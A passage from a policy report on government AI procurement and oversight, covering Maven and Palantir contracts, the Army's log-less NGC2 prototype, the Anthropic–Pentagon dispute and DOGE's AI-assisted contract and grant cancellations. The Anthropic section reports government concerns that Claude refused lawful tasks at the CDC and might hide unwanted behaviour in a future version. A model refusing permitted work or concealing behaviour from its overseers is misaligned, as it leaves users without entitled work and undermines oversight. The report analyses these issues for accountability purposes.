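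| Writing a new contract | Terms that fit the task | Can take up to two years, according to VA officials |

GSA acquired a chatbot in the first way when a vendor added one, unrequested, to software GSA was buying to track building maintenance. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* raises the similar problem of how local governments can review AI that may bypass the usual bidding process. A review that begins with a request for bids will not cover features added later through a software update.

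The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, wanted generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing disaster damage. A new contract would have taken too long, so FEMA used an existing one, under which officials could not require the vendor to do further testing after the award. For another tool, which assessed damage from aerial images, FEMA had not secured the right to share the results with state and federal partners, who need them after a disaster.

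FEMA staff also noticed that the damage tool was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but wrote nothing down for colleagues. FEMA then extended its use of the vendor by 12 months. A FEMA official in another state could have relied on the tool without knowing about a weakness the agency had already found. Homeland Security said in February 2026 that it had retired both tools.

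VA lost knowledge in the same way. In January 2023 it dropped software that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the cost. The decision was sensible, but officials did not record what they had learned, even though VA was buying other AI for suicide prevention. All four agencies have since agreed to require staff to collect such lessons, and Homeland Security planned to change its guidance by July 2026.

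Agencies need technical experts as well as better contract language. A right to test a model is of little use to an office where nobody can design the test. Officials at all the agencies said they had too few of these experts, and VA staff struggled to write criteria for choosing between bidders.

### Maven from Google to Palantir

Control over an AI system can shift over several contracts, as it did with Project Maven. The Pentagon launched the project in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the image-recognition technology. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the work, and their protest led the company not to renew its contract. The project continued because other companies were willing to do the work.

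Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements so that it could get new capabilities as fast as possible. They later found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliveries because the contracts didn't clearly specify what the vendors owed. NGA officials have since added measures of model performance to follow-on contracts.

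Those lessons concern the NGA's own Maven programme, which uses computer vision to find possible targets in imagery. The Maven Smart System, the platform staff use to work through targets, is a Palantir product with separate contracts. Because the names are similar, it is easy to mistakenly assume that one has the other's safeguards.

In May 2024, Palantir won a five-year contract to provide the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The contract's ceiling, the most the Pentagon can order under it, was $480 million. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The ceiling doesn't show how much Palantir has received.

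NATO bought its version in March 2025, about six months after setting out what it needed, which is very fast for an alliance of 32 countries. It did not publish the price, and the public in those countries can't read the terms on which an American company supplies software for the alliance's operational headquarters.

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. This status gives a system its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. Feinberg wrote that the change would bring "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear lines of accountability. His memo contained almost two dozen instructions, including one to move Maven's contracts to an existing Army agreement with Palantir. By early December, no public statement appeared to confirm that the Pentagon had finished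 the transition on time.

The memo also transfers oversight from the NGA, which had administered the platform and held the power to authorise its operation. The Pentagon's AI office takes over administration, and the under secretary for research and engineering, who supervises that office, takes over authorisation. Both jobs therefore remain within one organisation, but the new one is also responsible for spreading AI quickly, and Feinberg let it adjust the timetable if any step would slow Maven's delivery.

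Supporters have a good argument for making Maven a program of record. Emelia Probasco, the defence researcher who studied the 18th Airborne Corps' use of Maven, told DefenseScoop that the services start to organise training and maintenance only when a system gets that status. Formal training could help reviewers who misunderstand what Maven checks. But Probasco also thinks Maven grew so fast because it had very little structure, and she worries that the new status could stifle it.

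A former senior defence official was more concerned about dependence. If Palantir makes Maven the platform on which all others run, the official said in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), "that would lock them in for a decade." There are already signs of this, as Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). These replacements save staff from switching between screens but leave them with fewer systems to go back to.

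How hard it would be for the Pentagon to leave the platform depends on what the government owns, and official descriptions differ. Cameron Stanley, the AI chief, called the platform Palantir's "software-as-a-service product". According to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, a Marine Corps message in October 2026 described it as government-owned and contractor-operated, and said the department owns the data and interfaces. Both descriptions could be partly right if the Pentagon owns the data and interfaces but rents the software. In that case, it could take its data to a competitor but might have to rebuild the workflows in which people approve targets.

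The same month, the Marine Corps opened Maven to every level of its organisation. Terrill reported that its previous licence had covered only certain commands, on one secret network. The Pentagon, Palantir and the Marine Corps did not immediately answer questions about the contract's value, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

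### The Army prototype that kept no logs

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control system is meant to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders on one network. In July 2025 the Army gave a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, an agreement worth about $100 million to build a prototype. The team included Palantir and Microsoft. The agreement was an "other transaction" agreement, which falls outside the normal purchasing rules. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* quotes General James Rainey describing a new relationship with industry based on "shared purpose, speed, and trust".

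On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication prototype, wrote a memo that called for treating it as "very high risk". "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, and the Army could not verify that the software was secure. According to Reuters' account of the memo, carried in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. Outside companies' applications were running without an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessing.

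The memo was about cybersecurity, but the missing logs would also have hindered any inquiry into a bad decision. If a commander had used the prototype when approving a strike, investigators could not have established from its records which reports the commander had opened. In *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau reports that Chiulli blamed "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight or process".

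Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that the team had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Chiulli's supervisor, Leonel Garciga, told Stone (2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*) that many problems had taken only days or weeks to fix and that he thought one application still had some vulnerabilities.

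These replies are plausible, since prototypes exist partly to reveal faults, and an Army official found these ones before the system reached most units. But the replies are more specific about flaws in code than about logs, and none of those published explains how the Army now records what users do. The public learned of the problem only because somebody leaked the memo.

The Army has since described a stricter process. Joe Welch, who oversees its command-and-control modernisation, said every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before operational use, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). The Army also paid Lockheed Martin's team to develop a rival to Anduril's data layer, the shared software that connects the applications. The two companies worked in parallel for nearly a year before the Army chose Anduril's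 version in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026). The new contract starts with $162.8 million to extend the system to a corps in the Pacific. Paying for two prototypes costs more at first, but it gave the Army another supplier to turn to while most of the money was still unspent.

### Britain's contracts with Palantir

The British Ministry of Defence has relied less on competition. In 2022 it signed a three-year agreement with Palantir worth £75 million. In September 2025 the two announced a partnership. Palantir promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain, and the two planned to look for military work worth up to £750 million over five years. At the end of 2025 the ministry awarded Palantir another contract without inviting other bids. It was worth about £240 million, more than three times as much as the 2022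 agreement.

British procurement law allows a direct award in some circumstances, including when changing supplier would cause incompatibility and disproportionate technical difficulty. This exception is reasonable because forcing a headquarters to change its software during operations could be dangerous, and using the same supplier as NATO and the United States makes it easier to share information. But it also means that if the ministry accepts a small contract that makes changing supplier difficult, that difficulty can later justify a much larger contract without competition.

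Competition affects oversight as well as price. A ministry with two credible bidders can make access to logs a condition of the contract, but a ministry with only one possible supplier can only request it. Without a competition, the public has only the ministry's and Palantir's word that Palantir's software is the best available, although it may well be. The public also has no rival offer to compare on terms for testing the software or leaving the contract.

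### Fast buying and slower review

Critics of defence technology often underrate the case for buying quickly. VA officials told GAO that after two years of contracting, an agency is no longer buying innovation. A GSA official compared today's AI companies to the search engines of the early 2000s, when an agency could easily have committed to AltaVista just before Google overtook it. Slow buying can also lead to deaths. The Minab strike relied on an outdated target database whose replacement was years behind schedule.

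Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, said of the new command system that the biggest risk to national security is "not moving fast enough", according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). He argued that the side that can sense a target, process the data and strike fastest wins. That is a reason to want a fast system, but not a reason for the Army to skip checking that it has the right target.

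According to ExecutiveGov, Stanley has said that the Pentagon now chooses some vendors in days instead of months, and that short videos can satisfy the competition requirement. A video is a reasonable way to learn what a product does, but it can't show how often the product is wrong on the buyer's own data or whether the company will hand over its logs.

An agency can avoid much of the conflict by buying small amounts quickly and saving the demanding review for the decision to expand. The NGA's Maven officials gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones. VA's suicide-prevention software never got past the trial stage, so the agency lost little by dropping it. But an agency loses bargaining power as its staff come to depend on a product. Maven's users doubled in about nine months, and few commanders would welcome a pause for testing during a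 war. Terms on logs, updates and exit therefore belong in the first small contract, when a vendor still wants to win the larger one.

### What unpublished terms leave unknown

Outsiders know the maximum value of Maven's contract and roughly how many people use the platform, but not how long its logs must be kept, whether Palantir can change a model without notice, or what the company would owe if its software failed. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment, citing operational security, when DefenseScoop asked about Maven's move to a program of record. In Britain, when NHS England published its contract with Palantir in 2023, most of the pages were wholly or partly blacked out, according to the Good Law Project, a legal campaign group.

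Some of this secrecy is justified. A list of Maven's data sources would help an enemy deceive it, and companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their prices and designs. But an enemy would probably gain little from learning that the Pentagon has the right to test an update before using it. Governments could publish a one-page summary of the six kinds of term for each major system and keep the rest secret.

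Redactions also prevent readers from telling whether a contract has a strong clause or lacks one entirely. GAO's auditors, who could read the unredacted contracts, found early Maven contracts that left out the requirements needed to hold vendors to account, and a FEMA contract with no way to demand more testing. For the Minab strike, the full contract might show whether Palantir's staff at Central Command had any duty to correct officers who expected Maven to catch old intelligence.

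## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses

Few people outside government can read the Pentagon's AI contracts, but much of its dispute with Anthropic is public because the company sued and the government had to file its emails and memos in court. The dispute was over an "any lawful use" clause, which would have removed Anthropic's own limits on lawful military uses of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two.

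### From a $200 million contract to a ban

In July 2025 Anthropic and three other American companies each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil portal, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction.

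| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms in all Pentagon contracts for AI services |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth bars military contractors from any commercial activity with the company |
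| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Anthropic is a supply-chain risk, under two separate laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| 26 March | The California court suspends Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and one designation |
| 8 April | The Washington court declines to suspend the other designation |
| 1 May | By this date, xAI, Google and six other companies have agreed to supply AI for classified systems |

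At the February meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He threatened either to exclude the company as a security risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of its designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here."

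Anthropic could afford to lose the $200 million contract. Spread over two years, it was worth less than 1% of the company's annualised revenue in February. But the company estimated that the wider bans would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A smaller firm that depended on defence work would have found it much harder to refuse the Pentagon.

### The case against a vendor's veto

The Pentagon's main argument is about democratic authority, since voters choose the president, Congress funds the armed forces, and commanders answer to both, whereas a company answers to its owners. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supports the administration's position, argues that a company embedded in military systems can't reasonably keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This argument applies whether or not Anthropic's two limits are wise. Another supplier might object to defending a particular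 ally, and many people who like Anthropic's limits would not want that supplier to have a veto.

The Pentagon also worries that a model might refuse a task at a critical moment. According to a court declaration by Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A crew with seconds to respond to incoming missiles would not have time to call.

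The evidence that Claude would fail in this way is weaker than the argument. The government pointed to refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The limits in the Pentagon's version were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, and it could not change or shut down a model after the Pentagon had installed it. In court, the government stopped arguing that Claude might be shut down during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might hide unwanted behaviour in a future version.

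An any-lawful-use clause would not solve either problem, because a model can still refuse a request that its contract permits. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it, and those tests could include a large set of lawful military requests to measure how often Claude refuses. A refusal is also easier to notice than a wrong recommendation, because an officer who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere but may not realize when the model has identified the wrong building.

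### Anthropic's case for its two limits

Anthropic said today's most advanced models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons", and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing military expertise. A developer may well know about failures that a customer has not seen. If it sells a model for a task it believes the model can't do safely, it shares responsibility for the consequences.

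The Pentagon can reply that it can test a weapon itself and accept the remaining risk. A warning with full test results would give commanders the developer's knowledge and leave the decision to them. But Anthropic is also a seller, and a seller can ordinarily refuse to supply a product for a use it considers dangerous.

Anthropic defended the limit on surveillance on different grounds, arguing that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Many people would agree, but this is mainly a political judgment about what the law should forbid. The Pentagon's argument about democratic authority therefore has more force here than against a claim about reliability.

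Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which makes it harder to describe Anthropic's position as a veto over operations. The military still kept using Claude to support its operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting repeated in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Hegseth had used two laws. The first, Section 3252, dates from 2010 and covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under FASCSA can take its case directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

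On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Question | California, Section 3252 | D.C. Circuit, FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
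| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes, and the government had no evidence of one | No |
| Was the decision reasonable? | No, and the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext | Yes |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, because it had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, because it got prompt notice and a chance to respond |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No, it was a response to a refused contract term |

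The wording of the two laws explains the disagreement about motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse some tasks. He accepted that the company did so "with noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read FASCSA as also requiring malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

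The courts also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. The D.C. Circuit treated the refusals at the disease-control agency and a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation as reasonable grounds for concern. Lin described the overseas dispute as a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use.

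The difference in wording can't explain the courts' disagreement about free speech, since both applied the same First Amendment. Lin relied partly on a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael also wrote that the risk had increased when the company insisted on limits stricter than the law, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. The timing doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because Amodei rejected the clause and published his reasons on the same day.

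Lin was also reviewing measures that went further than removing one product from military systems. Trump's order covered agencies with no role in defence, and the government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. These broader measures are easier to see as punishment. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI vendors, so it could have stopped buying Claude without calling Anthropic a security risk. The government replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Michael's memo had not given that reason.

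The Pentagon's own checks on the designation were weak. Its regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any.

### How far the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could extend

AI companies generally train their models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading most of them could be said to manipulate their products. Their protection would then depend on the law's other requirements, such as the rule that exclusion must be necessary for national security. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of whether a logistics contractor could become a supply-chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.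 Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in its rehearing request that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

The majority argues that someone has to weigh the dangers of using a new technology against the dangers of doing without it, and that the Constitution gives this job to the president and the defence secretary (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judges are poorly placed to predict how software will perform in a war, but deference to officials is easier to justify when they have followed their own procedures for assessing the risk.

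The ruling may also discourage vendors from being candid. Reviewers depend on developers to tell them where a model is weak, and a company that saw Anthropic lose military business may be more guarded about its own model's limits. Employees of other AI companies raised a similar concern in a brief to the California court.

### Events since September

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*). The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December.

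For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Steptoe reported that, as of 19 October, the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order needed to apply the ban broadly.

Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He said that Anthropic's terms prohibit weapons development, but according to RedState's account of the case, the company had permitted it. Michael may have meant the standard terms that contractors accept.

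### Limits set by legislation

Some people on both sides would prefer Congress to set the limits. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, and that companies should help inform these decisions, "not make them alone", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A law would apply to every vendor, whereas if a single company refuses, the Pentagon just turns to a competitor, as happened when Google left Project Maven and again when eight companies agreed to supply classified systems without Anthropic. Congress also has the democratic authority that Anthropic lacks, and its limits would bind a defence secretary who disagreed with them.

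Legislation is slow, though, and Congress would have to regulate systems that its defence committees have struggled to get information about. A Senate committee approved provisions on human judgment in June, which shows that members are willing to try. Until a law passes, contracts may be the only way to set a limit that the Pentagon can't change on its own.

OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for "high-stakes automated decisions". If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that sound much like the ones it rejected from Anthropic. The wording may differ in important ways that outsiders can't see without the full contracts. For example, OpenAI's contracts may prohibit only uses that the Pentagon already considers unlawful.

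### Human review after the rulings

Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, or how carefully an officer must check its recommendations. Anthropic's limit applied to weapons that act without a person, so it appears to have allowed the use of Claude within Maven to rank targets for human approval. It probably would have allowed this even if an officer approved each target after two seconds.

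An any-lawful-use clause adds no requirement for human review of AI recommendations. It leaves the matter to the law of war and to Pentagon policies such as Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite. OpenAI's ban on high-stakes automated decisions addresses the problem more directly, but the Pentagon could argue that a decision is not automated if an officer signs it.

A vendor that wanted to require careful human review would also struggle to check that it was happening. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or how staff used the answers. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores. To enforce such a term, a vendor would need the Pentagon to share its approval logs or let an inspector with security clearance read them.

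## What efficiency claims say and omit about who decides

The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, a six-page memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, is mostly about speed. In one sentence of it, Hegseth demanded terms allowing any lawful use. Official statements like this are good evidence of what leaders want their staff to measure and reward, but weaker evidence of how anyone reaches a decision, so it helps to compare them with prompts, emails and court records.

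### The Pentagon's January 2026 memo

In the strategy, addressed to senior leaders and commanders, Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon's AI office must measure how quickly priority projects deploy, how many people use AI systems and what "mission impact" the systems have. Funding will depend mainly on usage and impact. Hegseth did not mention accuracy or the share of errors that reviewers catch, though an official could count both as part of mission impact.

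Hegseth also listed "blockers" to eliminate, including those in data sharing, security authorisation, contracting, and testing and certification. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. On its face, that power could extend to department policies such as Directive 3000.09, although the directive gives its own waiver power to the deputy secretary.

Commanders learn from tests when to distrust a tool, and a useful test can be quick, though some testing rules may well waste time. The illustrative unit described earlier has 480 hours of review time a day. Checking 200 planted errors would take 96 hours, or a fifth of one day's work, which would fit within a 30-day deadline.

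The memo makes some kinds of refusal harder. An office that denies the AI office's request for data must justify the denial to an under secretary within seven days, and exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a funding review, but nobody has to justify relying on a tool. Britain's Home Office gave its caseworkers a similar incentive when it asked them to explain rejections but not acceptances.

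Each of the seven priority projects has a single "accountable" leader, who must show progress every month. One project covers decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth did not specify in the strategy memo who will review its recommendations or who will answer for a wrong one. Existing rules or the memo's classified annex may cover this, and commanders keep their duties under the law of war. Annett and Giordano, writing for the National Defense University, nevertheless see the Pentagon's AI push as a "reconfiguration of decision-making authority". The memo alone shows only that leaders now face consequences for moving slowly and no new ones for acting on bad advice.

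Such language can affect oversight. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), clinical staff used AI chat tools without adequate safeguards, according to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*. VA's inspector general found that leaders' emphasis on "reducing barriers to innovation" had influenced their decisions about oversight. The leaders had compared generative AI to a search engine, although a search engine finds documents and a chatbot writes new text. VA accepted the inspector general's recommendations.

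### Discretion and the people who design systems

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, a 2002 article by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, uses Dutch student grants and traffic fines to explain how software can shift authority without any change in the law. Officials once decided each case using their own judgment within the rules. Later they entered facts into a program that narrowed their choices. Eventually the software settled routine cases, and few officials dealt with individual citizens.

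Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had moved from officials to the people who designed the system. A designer who decides how software will recognise a student living away from home, for example, decides it for every student. They thought this could make the law's application more uniform, since an applicant's result would no longer depend on which official handled the case. But legislatures and courts, used to supervising officials, had little practice in supervising software designers. Among other remedies, Bovens and Zouridis proposed opening the decision rules inside these systems to the public.

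Language models have made it much easier to become such a designer. Turning a statute into conventional software takes months and forces someone to define each term. Anyone can write a prompt in an afternoon, and if it leaves a term undefined, the model still produces an answer.

Five questions help to find where the authority lies in a particular workflow:

1. Who chose the aim, such as saving money or finding fraud?
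2. Who set the threshold at which a case gets flagged?
3. Who chose the data that the system and its reviewers see?
4. Who can refuse a recommendation, and what does refusing cost them?
5. Who must explain the result, and to whom?

An official who did not choose the aim, the threshold or the data can still hold real authority if refusing the AI's recommendation is easy. If refusing is impossible or very difficult, the official's signature is weak evidence of who decided.

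### The review of contracts at Veterans Affairs

On 26 February 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days, in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting body. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had 76,000 contracts. On his second day in the job, DOGE software engineer Sahil Lavingia finished the first version of an AI tool for sorting them, according to ProPublica.

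ProPublica later obtained the code and the prompts. Lavingia had instructed a language model to label contracts "munchable", meaning fit to cancel, if they didn't directly support patient care. He did not define important terms such as "core medical/benefits". The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that VA already had under contract.

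The model flagged internet service for VA offices. It also flagged maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, after failing to extract any information about the contract. Its output listed the reason as a lack of evidence that the contract involved direct clinical support. In effect, the model treated missing information as grounds for cancellation, much as Robodebt treated silence as grounds for a debt. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or $37 billion in total, though some were worth only thousands.

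Someone also adjusted the threshold for flagging contracts. ProPublica found that the clarifications added after earlier mistakes all dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few. Lavingia thought one passage probably dated from a session in which a DOGE colleague had complained that the tool wasn't aggressive enough. A few lines of text could change which VA contracts were flagged without any VA official issuing a new policy.

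VA employees made the final decisions. Lavingia said he knew others would vet his list, and VA said it cancelled contracts only after multiple reviews by its staff. The department's inspector general reported in September 2026 that VA had generally followed the rules for ending contracts. But the deadlines were very tight, according to *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026). A person with eight hours to review 200 contracts would have 2.4 minutes for each, while reading the 2,500 words given to the model takes about ten minutes.

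The inspector general counted 435 terminated contract actions. That total doesn't show how many the model had flagged, and some of the requests to cancel came from VA's own advisers and the General Services Administration. To measure the tool's influence, an auditor would need to know what the model recommended for each contract, how long a person spent on it and what that person decided.

### Grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities

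There is much more evidence about the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship, museums and archives, because grant holders sued. In May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) ruled in their favour. Judge Colleen McMahon's opinion relied on emails and sworn testimony.

NEH staff had already rated grants by their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox, one of two DOGE staff members assigned to the agency, then looked for more grants to cancel among those rated as unconnected. He gave ChatGPT a short description of each and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and was unsure what definition ChatGPT was using. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

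The words "at all" set about the lowest possible threshold. ChatGPT answered yes for a project to preserve recordings of Boston Pops concerts, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and an edition of ancient Roman laws. The government could not identify any case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning and kept the grant. Anyone who read these answers could have seen that some made no sense, so the government's failure to identify such a case is unusually strong evidence of rubber-stamping.

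By law, NEH's chairperson decides on grants. The acting chairman, Michael McDonald, didn't know that AI had written the reasons on his list. On 1 April 2025 he asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reason showed no connection with DEI, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff wrote the termination notices, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from outside NEH's email system. They had listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 of the previous administration's grants survived.

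DOGE used urgency to get its way. The day before McDonald's email, Fox told him in writing that "we're getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that they had received no such pressure from the White House and called the message a "time pressure tactic".

McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider". The judge did not accept this, partly because McDonald couldn't explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others. She ruled that DOGE had made the decisions without legal authority and had violated the grant holders' rights to free speech and equal protection. The government also argued that ChatGPT had caused any bias in the classifications. She replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". By that reasoning, officials who write the question and adopt the answers can't use the software to create a responsibility gap.

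Two people, not ChatGPT, took the decision away from McDonald. They had begun with keyword searches for words such as "tribal" and "equality". ChatGPT mainly made their blanket decision look like a series of individual ones. They could have cancelled the same grants without AI, but they would have had to write more than 1,000 reasons themselves.

The public learned this only through the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its official record, and none mentioned AI. The government produced about 3,700 more after the judge ordered a fuller search. A historian who had received only the termination letter could not have known there was a prompt to challenge. McDonald's signature can still mislead readers about who made the decisions. For example, the First Amendment Encyclopedia, hosted by Middle Tennessee State University, describes McDonald as having cancelled the grants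 using information from subordinates.

The judge ordered the government to rescind its termination letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The ruling may not be final, because the case is now before a federal appeals court, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

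### Reports to Congress drafted with AI

Reports to Congress are a means of oversight, because members use them to find out what an agency has done and to question its officials. Congress required 500 reports from the Pentagon in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures cited by Rogelberg. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that if he loaded "all the papers" into AI, it could draft a report in five hours instead of the 200 hours of staff time it would otherwise take.

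If all 1,400 reports were annual and AI saved 195 hours on each, the Pentagon would save 273,000 hours a year, about the annual work of 137 people. Michael gave only one example, so the real saving is probably much smaller. He also didn't say whether the five hours include checking the draft. Even if someone spent another 40 hours tracing every claim to its source, the Pentagon would still save 155 hours per report, so it has ample time for a thorough check.

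There is less evidence about quality. Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon deputy assistant secretary, said a short-staffed team had used AI to write a report and told him it was their best in five years. The team was judging its own work, and Glassman didn't name the report. Congressional staff would be better judges. The Pentagon could give them an AI draft and a conventional one on the same subject, without saying which was which, and ask what was missing from each.

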